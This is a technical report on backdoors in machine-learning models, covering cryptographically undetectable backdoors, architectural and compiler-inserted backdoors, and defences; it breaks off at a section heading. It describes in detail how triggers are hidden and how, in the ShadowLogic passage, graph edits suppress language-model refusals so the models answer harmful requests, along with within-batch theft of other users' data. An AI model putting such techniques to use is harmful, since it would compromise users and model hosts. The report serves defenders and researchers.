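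By that test, chat templates deserve a separate entry, because the weights haven't changed and a defender has to read the template. Altered architectures pass too, since a defender can look for unexpected operations in the computational graph. Compression backdoors also seem to pass, because a defender has to test the compressed model as well as the downloaded one. The same defence works for models that become malicious when merged, so MITRE could reasonably cover both with one sub-technique for models that become harmful after a user transforms them.

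The July rewording may have been meant to cover compression in general terms. But "deployment conditions" could equally refer to chat templates, which take effect only when compatible software runs the model. ATLAS's editors may have chosen general wording deliberately, since MITRE's design paper was written for ATT&CK and they may not follow it closely. By MITRE's own criteria, though, that would be a questionable decision.

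The histories fit better with the idea that a catalog's contents depend on who contributes. Fujitsu was a Secure AI partner in both phases, and Fujitsu Research of Europe worked on the chat-template attack. This doesn't show that Fujitsu proposed the sub-technique, but the company already had a working relationship with the people who maintain ATLAS. A university group with a paper on compression would have to use the public submission process, and academics may see little reason to do so once their paper is out. However, MITRE's staff cite the paper on sponge examples, so they clearly read academic papers themselves, which weakens this explanation.

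Attention to AI agents has probably lengthened the delay. Eleven of the fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 have "AI Agent" in their names, and none concerns a behaviour hidden in a model's weights or architecture. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the ATLAS team analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. OWASP has also turned its attention to agents. It announced its 2026 list together with a new standard for controlling them, and two of the four new sponsors, WitnessAI and Evoke Security, spoke mainly about agents in their statements.

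But most of this shift came years after researchers first published compression backdoors, so it can't explain the omission before 2025. It also hasn't kept out every backdoor. MITRE added the chat-template entry during its work on agents, perhaps because an altered template can redirect the tools an agent uses. A compressed model can run an agent too, so a contributor could make the same case to MITRE for adding compression backdoors.

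A researcher could test these explanations by submitting a compression attack to ATLAS along with a published experiment. If MITRE added a sub-technique within a few monthly releases, the entry was probably missing because nobody had proposed it. If MITRE instead added a sentence about compression to the Manipulate AI Model entry, that would suggest it keeps entries general on purpose, and defenders would still learn from the sentence that they should test the compressed model.

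## Mathematical proof: backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the test examines every weight. If those assumptions hold, no scanner can efficiently catch every backdoor. But the strongest proofs cover simplified models that few companies would deploy, and they don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a production model.

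*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents the founding results. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The trigger is a small change that the firm works out from its key, unlike the BadNets sticker, which anyone could copy.

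### What "undetectable" means

Researchers had often called a backdoor undetectable when it got past existing detectors. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first formal definition, which uses computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography.

Suppose a detector receives a model that came either from an honest training procedure or from the attacker's version of it. The detector's advantage is the difference between how often it flags each kind:

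advantage = | P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model) |

A detector that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. A detector that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02.

The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n, so 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

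This definition covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet. However, it only describes what happens as n grows, so a defender can't use it to determine how large n must be before detection becomes impractical.

Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions, which differ in what the detector can see:

- Black-box undetectability: the detector can submit inputs and read the outputs, but cannot look inside the model.
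- White-box undetectability: the detector has a complete description of the model, including its architecture and all its weights.

Both versions compare the backdoored model with models produced by a particular honest training procedure. A backdoor that is undetectable among models from one procedure could be detectable among models from another, so the usefulness of an undetectability claim depends on which procedure is used for the comparison.

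### A backdoor that checks for a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model. They begin with a simpler design based on a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An extra circuit computes one bit from each group and overrides the model's answer only if all n bits match the secret. An attacker who knows the secret can make any input pass by changing at most n of its numbers, while for anyone else a given input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of passing.

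Suppose the secret is a 128-bit tag and a tester tries 2⁴⁰ random inputs, which is about 1.1 trillion. The chance of hitting the tag is at most

2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷.

At a million inputs per second, this would take nearly 13 days. Testing a thousand times as long would raise the chance to only about 3 in 10²⁴.

The checksum has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone who reads the network can find the secret and use the backdoor. The full construction therefore uses a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme has a signing key, which produces a signature for a message, and a verification key, which checks signatures but can't produce them. The attack works as follows:

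1. The attacker generates both keys and builds only the verification key into the model.
2. The altered model treats every input as a message, a requested answer and a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid for that message and answer, the model gives the requested answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original model.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and the answer, then writes the signature into parts of the input that hardly matter.

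The security proof for this version relies on the difficulty of forging signatures, because the calculation above only covers random guessing and a clever tester might do better. Anyone who found an input on which the altered and original models disagreed would have found a valid signature without the signing key. Secure signature schemes exist as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

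The backdoor is also non-replicable. Someone who collects triggered inputs can't use them to make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Even a defender who reads all the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

But that defender may well see that something is wrong. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the verification logic is explicit in the weights and easy to find by inspection. This logic also runs as an extra circuit beside the original model, so the ATLAS entry on modified architectures would cover it.

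Fine-tuning the model may not remove the backdoor. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, so small changes to its weights typically don't affect the errors and training leaves them unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect an entire network from this kind of training. The attacker combines three copies of the network so that the output is their majority answer. A change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same and training changes nothing. A company that fine-tuned such a network on its own emails would see no improvement, which should make it suspicious. Protecting only the signature check would be less conspicuous, because the rest of the model could still learn.

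### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box proof applies to models built with random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. Such a model passes its input x through m cosine functions with random settings, and training decides only how much each one counts:

output = sign of [ w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) ]

Each g is a list of random numbers, one for each entry of the input x, and g·x means multiplying g and x entry by entry and adding up the results. Each b is a random offset. Training sets only the w's.

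The attacker runs this procedure faithfully on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. He picks a secret key k, another list of numbers, and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If g·k is 3.5, adding k raises the sum to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

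A detector would have to distinguish lists of g's that line up in this way along one unknown direction from ordinary random lists. This is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work had shown that an efficient solution to it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that, for arbitrary lattices, at least one of two such problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. An algorithm that worked only on lattices with some special structure would not disprove the assumption.

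This result covers only a model with one hidden layer whose weights stay random, whereas developers of modern language models train the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one random hidden layer, but leave open whether either backdoor would survive further training. The random-feature backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain the key.

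The key may give the attacker little advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker at finding small changes that alter the model's answer, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

An experiment published in September 2026 fits this criticism. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the backdoor in Python with standard numerical libraries. The backdoored model was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%), and the key changed 86.9% of its predictions. After they adjusted one parameter, the key changed more than 99% of them. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

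However, a random fake key also changed about 49% of predictions, so an outsider who could query the model could probably change a given prediction by trying a few random keys. In this model, the real key mainly made the attack more reliable.

Collins and colleagues warn that they chose the sizes of their models for convenience and have not shown that those sizes are cryptographically meaningful. Passing six tests is also a much weaker result than defeating every efficient test. They add that a defender who kept logs might notice the same offset in unrelated inputs, which the proof doesn't rule out because it covers only the model. This is still a working demonstration in a research setting, so it seems to meet ATLAS's definition of Feasible.

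### Obfuscated networks and transformers

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can easily understand how. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

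A backdoored model and a clean one sometimes give different outputs, so the proof needs a pseudorandom generator in addition to this guarantee. The generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The attacker stores one of these strings in the model, and the backdoor activates only on an input that contains the matching seed.

Suppose the stored string were truly random instead. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that it can produce a given random string is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input can open the backdoor, and the model behaves exactly like the clean one. The obfuscator therefore guarantees that no efficient test can tell these two models apart. No efficient test can tell a truly random string from the generator's output either, so none can distinguish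 the model with the working backdoor from the clean one.

Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, in which the prompt carries a hidden message, for instance in a pattern of deliberate spelling mistakes. They assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists but do not build one. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues say that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. The proof also compares the backdoored model only with honest models obfuscated in the same way. If our company downloaded an obfuscated model from a site where most models are not obfuscated, it could reasonably ask why the publisher had obfuscated it.

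Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, the backdoor uses cryptographic functions compiled into the model's weights, and no efficient adversary can elicit it, even one who reads those weights. A red team that only tried prompts would therefore have no realistic chance of activating it. But the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, because a defender might recognise the cryptographic circuit and reject the model without learning what the backdoor does.

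### Attempts to reach ordinary networks in 2026

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a white-box proof for already-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their attacker adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. On a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the experiments.

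The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with similar noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that this copy is no longer a naturally occurring model. A defender with the original weights could see that somebody had changed them, but the proof implies that she couldn't efficiently tell whether the change included a backdoor.

Another difficulty is that the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, while the proof treats the noisy copy as giving the same answers as the original. If the noisy copy does give the same answers, a tester with labelled images could efficiently detect the backdoor by looking for the lost accuracy. The guarantee concerns what happens as the layers grow, so it may be weak at the sizes used in the experiments.

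Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor without adding noise. Any network that separates two classes must contain an internal direction that distinguishes them. Their attacker strengthens one of these directions and computes a trigger that pushes inputs along it. They tested the attack on a ResNet and a vision transformer, two common kinds of image classifier, and none of five defences removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoor is undetectable.

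Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a more restricted class of models. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector. The first layer of these models multiplies n input numbers by a fixed random matrix to produce a smaller set of m numbers. Because the layer compresses its input, almost every randomly generated matrix maps some pairs of different inputs to nearly the same output, but such pairs are extremely hard to find. The attacker first chooses the difference between two inputs, then builds a matrix that gives nearly the same output for both. Finding such a pair wouldn't prove tampering, since models without a backdoor have them too.

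With this backdoor, an attacker can take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output, which could cause a security system to miss something or raise a false alarm. If the layer compresses n numbers to m, a detector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, this bound is roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The theorem also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

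| Backdoor | What a detector must distinguish it from | What the hiding depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The original model, using queries only | One-way functions |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The same kind of model with honest random numbers | Hard problems on arbitrary lattices |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | An honest model after the same obfuscation | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions |
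| Pattern under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | The original model with noise added | The difficulty of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data |
| Strengthened direction (Eggen and colleagues) | An honestly trained model | A conjecture |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | An honest model that meets the same constraints | No unproved assumption, though keeping others from finding such pairs requires hard lattice problems |

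### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The paper illustrates the method with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and the total is then x + y. If the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be correct, so the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

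A similar method works on a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input, meaning they change at a steady rate along any straight line. Given a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through it and extrapolates from the answers to estimate the true answer for that input. She repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. She chooses the points so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary input, because an accurate model usually answers those correctly. The method needs no labelled data or access to the weights.

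It needs a very accurate starting model, because errors grow with the number of input features. With 1,000 features, the basic theorem requires the model's errors on most inputs to be at most 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the final answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues have related methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All of these methods require the true answers to have a known, simple structure, and there is little reason to think that the right reply to a customer's email has such a structure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

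The 2022 paper makes two other suggestions. One is to average the model's answers over copies of the input with slight noise added, so that a small trigger has little effect. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can get around this with a larger trigger.

Their other suggestion is to make the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the customer can trust. This would stop the random-feature attack, which tampers only with the random numbers. But it would give the trainer considerably more work, and it wouldn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the procedure. It also wouldn't help our company, which downloads a finished model from someone it has no contract with.

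### When a defender can catch the trigger

A defender could also let the backdoor stay in the model and try to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
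3. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender collects the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. If ε is small, few of the samples will be corrupted, and a majority vote over several predictions makes the method more reliable.

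How well any defence can work depends on how flexible the class of functions the attacker can choose from is. Its VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. Let ε be the share of inputs the attacker can corrupt. If the defender has unlimited computing power, her lowest achievable chance of failure is proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% she would get by guessing. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the product is 0.001, so a good defence exists. If d is still 1,000 but ε is one in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guess.

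Defence is harder with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, and that for decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is faster than learning. But under cryptographic assumptions that include secure obfuscation, no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can compute anything those circuits can, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks either. An efficient defence might still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces, since these could have more structure than an arbitrary circuit.

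Even the positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions would be interchangeable, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but require the true answers to have a simple structure. Real attackers usually choose their triggers. For example, a stop sign with a yellow sticker in a chosen place is not a random draw from photographs of traffic signs.

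## Experiments on backdoors built into a model's architecture

A backdoor built into a model's architecture can still work after someone retrains the model from scratch. Researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2022 and have since put architectural backdoors into language models. Replacing the architecture removes the backdoor if the replacement comes from a source the attacker hasn't tampered with. ATLAS lists the attack as AML.T0018.001.

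### One added branch

Suppose a security camera uses a model that gives each image two scores, one for "person" and one for "nobody", and reports whichever is higher. An attacker adds a branch that reads the image directly and computes a number t, which is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The branch then changes one of the scores:

final "nobody" score = learned score + 100 × t

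| Image of a person | "Person" score | "Nobody" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 6 | 2 | Person |
| With trigger | 6 | 102 | Nobody |
| No trigger, after retraining | 9 | −3 | Person |
| With trigger, after retraining | 9 | 97 | Nobody |

The attacker computes t with fixed operations, such as additions and comparisons, that contain no weights, so training can't change them. The owner's training images don't contain the trigger, so t is 0 on all of them and the model learns as if the branch weren't there.

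This works less well if t is sometimes a little above 0 on ordinary images. The branch then causes errors during training, and the model may learn weights that cancel it out. An attacker therefore needs a trigger that rarely occurs by accident.

### The checkerboard experiment

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, first designed a backdoor that responded to a small block of white pixels. Ordinary photographs could trigger it because many contain white areas. The researchers switched to a checkerboard of three by three pixels and made the backdoor's branch of the network respond only where white and black pixels appeared close together. When triggered, the branch added very large values to the model's internal calculations, which overwhelmed the effect of the rest of the image.

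They compared this backdoor with two that sit in the weights. BadNets creates one by poisoning the training data, and in the "handcrafted" attack, the attacker edits a trained model's weights directly. The accuracy figures below are for a standard set of small images in ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
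|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded slowly | Gone |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remained | Remained |

The researchers trained a model with each attack 50 times and reported the accuracy of the best run. An attacker could likewise train many models and publish the best one.

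For the fine-tuning test, the researchers further trained backdoored models that recognised German traffic signs on Belgian ones. For the retraining test, they erased all the weights and trained the models to recognise 12 celebrities, again 50 times for each attack. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy to about the level of chance. In one example, the model labelled every photograph containing the trigger as Will Smith. The attacker couldn't have picked that name in advance, because the branch affected all the possible answers in the same way.

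The two weight-based attacks could not have survived this test, because the researchers had erased the weights, the only place those backdoors existed. The more informative result is that the models didn't learn to ignore the added branch in 50 new training runs.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also modified a program that designs architectures automatically to make it favour designs sensitive to a trigger. The program found some, but the effect was too weak to change many answers, and fine-tuning removed it within a few passes through the data. They concluded that a lasting backdoor needs a path from input to output with no weights that training could adjust to counteract it.

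### Arbitrary triggers and twelve designs

The 2022 backdoor could detect only a checkerboard, and it slightly reduced the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues removed both limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024). They used ordinary model operations to build logic gates, the basic yes-or-no components of a computer circuit. Since such gates can implement any yes-or-no rule, an attacker can choose any trigger pattern.

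The backdoor's trigger detectors can output exactly 0 when the trigger is absent. In a test of whether a branch with such a detector affects normal training, models trained with and without the branch from the same random starting point ended up with exactly the same weights, down to the last bit.

They also describe a branch that can't be unlearned even if the trigger appears in the training data:

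final output = original output × (1 − t)

When t is 1, every output is 0 whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing from examples that contain the trigger.

Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors by three choices the attacker makes. The backdoor can detect its trigger with stored constants or with operations alone. Its signal can travel separately from the model's normal calculations, through them, or in and out of them at several points. The attacker can force a particular answer or just prevent the correct one. Together, these choices give 12 types.

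The researchers built all twelve backdoors into an image classifier. Each one worked on 100% of triggered images and left clean accuracy unchanged. Ten needed only 6 to 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the model by 3.5% to 8%, which a user might not notice, but the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower.

### Backdoors in language models

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, applied the idea to language models in *ShadowLogic*. They added operations to the stored computational graphs of two small open models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. When a prompt began with a secret phrase, these operations shifted the model's internal values in a direction that suppresses refusals.

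The researchers tested the models on a standard set of harmful requests. The unaltered models complied with none of them. With the backdoor active, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. Responses took about 1.2% longer.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can already remove its refusals by changing the weights. This attack is more useful against a company that hosts the altered model, because the attacker can get harmful answers from a service that seems to refuse them.

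Schulz and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. They thought it probably would, based on a HiddenLayer experiment with a small image model that detects people. In that experiment, Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared a backdoor in the graph with one they had trained into the weights:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Triggered images that gave the attacker's answer |
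|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the weight backdoor completely, since 35.7% is about what the model without a backdoor scored. The comparison somewhat overstates the graph backdoor's advantage, because the weight backdoor was a poor one that lowered clean accuracy by over nine points. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a scanner for this kind of attack. But the result agrees with the earlier studies, and the graph backdoor kept working when the researchers converted the model to two other file formats.

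In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into models that work with both text and images. Depending on the version, a chosen word made the model refuse harmless questions, call harmful images safe, or identify other makes of car as BMWs. The refusal attack worked on at least 98.7% of questions containing the chosen word in the two models they tested. None of these attacks required access to the victim's data.

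### Leaking data between users

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware better. Each answer should depend only on its own request. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues added branches to a model's architecture that let an answer depend on other requests in the batch.

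The attacker sends a request containing the trigger and waits for it to be processed in the same batch as another user's request. One version of the branch then gives the attacker a copy of the other user's answer, and another replaces that answer with one the attacker controls. Both always work once the branch recognises the trigger, because they copy data from one position in the batch to another. Together they added 19 operations to a model that already had more than 4,000.

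To learn another user's question as well as the answer, the attacker can steer the model into repeating the question in its answer. In tests on three small language models, the most effective version of the attack made the model do this 93% to 100% of the time. The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, so the attack suits eavesdropping on strangers better than targeting one person.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a computational graph for such leaks. It numbers the users in a batch and follows their data through every operation. For each value in the graph, it records the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 3 is marked (3, 3). If an operation combines it with data from user 7, the result is marked (3, 7), and no later operation can narrow that range back to a single user. If every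 output is marked with only its own user's number, the program has proved that the graph keeps users' data separate.

The program took no more than 30 minutes on any of the 1,680 model files from Hugging Face it was tested on. It proved 361 of them safe, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. It can't analyse a model's graph if, for example, it has no rule for one of the operations or can't fix the size of the data in advance.

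Each proof covers only the input sizes tested, so an attacker could design a backdoor that activates at a different size. The proofs also hold only if the compiler and server are trustworthy. And the program would accept a backdoor like ShadowLogic, which affects only the request that contains the trigger.

The 269 leaks were accidental side effects of dynamic quantization, which rounds a model's internal values while it runs. In these models, the size of the rounding step depended on the largest and smallest values across the whole batch of users' requests. Suppose the values for your request run from −1 to 1. With 255 steps, each step is about 0.008. If another user's request contains a value of 4, the range becomes −1 to 4 and each step grows to about 0.02, which slightly changes your answer.

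Küchler and colleagues thought this might be difficult to exploit. A year later, in *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used it without a backdoor to recover 99.6% to 100% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in another user's text. Their attacker knew which model was running, shared a batch with one victim and could see the probability of the model's top choice for each token. Calculating a separate rounding step for each token stops the leak. Many servers already do this, but Foerster and colleagues found that one 8-bit mode of the popular server vLLM did not by default.

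### Retraining a model and replacing its architecture

In all of these experiments, the defender kept the attacker's architecture, so the results don't show that architectural backdoors are impossible to remove, even if they survive retraining.

| What the user does | Backdoor in the weights | Backdoor in the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data | Often weakened or removed | Remains |
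| Erases the weights and retrains the downloaded architecture | Removed | Remains |
| Loads the downloaded weights into a trusted architecture | Remains | Removed |
| Trains a trusted architecture from scratch on clean data | Removed | Removed |

The first two rows come from the experiments, and the last two follow from where each backdoor is stored. The third row is the most useful for the company in our example, because loading weights into a clean copy of the architecture takes almost no compute compared with retraining. The model should work normally afterwards, since Langford and colleagues got identical weights with and without the branch.

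A trustworthy architecture can be hard to find. The company can use the original developer's definition for a well-known model, but the publisher's definition may be the only one available for a new or heavily customised model. Briglia and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's software has an option to run model code supplied by the publisher, and that widely used models from Microsoft and Salesforce require this option. A user who turns it on for an unfamiliar model accepts the publisher's architecture along with the weights. Even if the definition is clean, a malicious compiler could add a branch later.

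### Inspecting code and graphs

Without a trusted copy, somebody has to examine the architecture. Langford and colleagues tested how well 11 people from one university's computer science department could do this. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were PhD candidates.

In the first part, participants compared pairs of model definitions, spending a minute on each definition, and chose the one they preferred. They didn't know that some contained backdoors. When one definition in a pair had a backdoor, participants chose that one 12 times out of 36, or 33%. They mostly gave reasons like simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

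In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor is and gave participants two minutes to look for one in each file. Participants identified the backdoor in 11 of the 30 reviews of backdoored files (37%). (The text of the paper has 10 out of 55, but the 55 includes reviews of clean files.) They also suspected something harmless in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean files. Success ranged from four out of five reviews for one model to one out of eight for another.

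The 37% is not a reliable estimate of how often professional reviewers would succeed, because the study had so few people and gave them so little time. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal. Participants did worse in a similar 2026 study by Briglia and colleagues, which gave 14 people, including three from industry, 15 minutes with four files, two of which contained backdoors. After a warning and five more minutes, one person had found one of the backdoors and nobody had found the other. The task was easier than a real review, in which reviewers must first work out which files to read.

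Automated rules can also miss these backdoors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. Langford and colleagues then built a backdoor that reads only the model's output values, so it has no such connection. Banning the operations used to build logic gates is also difficult, because Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to make one type of gate from just four operations.

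They also asked two chatbots to examine the six backdoored files from their study in January 2024. Google's Bard found about half of the backdoors, while the free version of ChatGPT found almost none. Today's models are far better at reading code, so these results are a poor guide to what a defender could do now.

Comparing a graph with a known good copy is more promising. Schulz and colleagues recommend a public registry of checksums for trusted graphs, but they didn't test how well one would work. Like any checksum, it would miss backdoors planted by the publisher. It would also raise false alarms, because converting or optimising a model legitimately changes its graph. A tool that lists the differences between the two graphs would help more, although Childress and colleagues warn that inspection can miss malicious logic spread across many parts of a large graph.

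### Catching the trigger while the model runs

A defender who can't find the branch may still be able to stop the trigger from reaching it intact. Langford and colleagues put a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the input slightly, so the attacker's pattern no longer matches the one that activates the branch. They report that this disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The branch remains, though, and a different input might activate it.

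Briglia and colleagues tried to detect when a backdoor activates. Their detector measures how much a model's internal values change from one layer to the next, learns what is normal from clean examples, and flags unusual requests. On one model, it caught 92.4% of triggered requests and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On another, it caught all 500 triggered requests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones.

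Even with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, if ten requests in a million contained the trigger, the detector would flag them along with about 26,000 harmless ones. But it can identify which word contributed most to an alert, and on the second model this was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases. A security team could therefore look for a word that recurs across alerts instead of reading each request.

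## Experiments on backdoors introduced by the compiler

A company can inspect a model's weights and architecture, find nothing wrong, and still run a backdoored program, because the compiler rewrites the model after the inspection. A malicious compiler can insert a backdoor into any model it processes. An attacker can also publish weights that an uncompromised compiler turns into a backdoored model. This requires less access, since the attacker only has to upload a file.

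### Why the compiled program differs from the model

When a compiler prepares a model written in a general framework such as PyTorch, it first simplifies the computational graph, often by merging neighbouring operations. It then arranges the calculations to suit the chip, for instance by splitting a long sum between several cores.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a compiler rewrites a model's arithmetic. The model computes 0.1x + 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler combines the constants in advance, so the compiled model computes 0.1x + 0.2. The two calculations are mathematically equal, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4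 from left to right gives 100, because rounding discards each 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 101.

Chen and colleagues ran 100 random test images through three classifiers before and after compilation. Compilation changed the models' scores every time, by less than a millionth, but didn't change any predicted labels. A developer who ran the same test would reasonably conclude that compilation was harmless.

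### ImpNet: a malicious compiler

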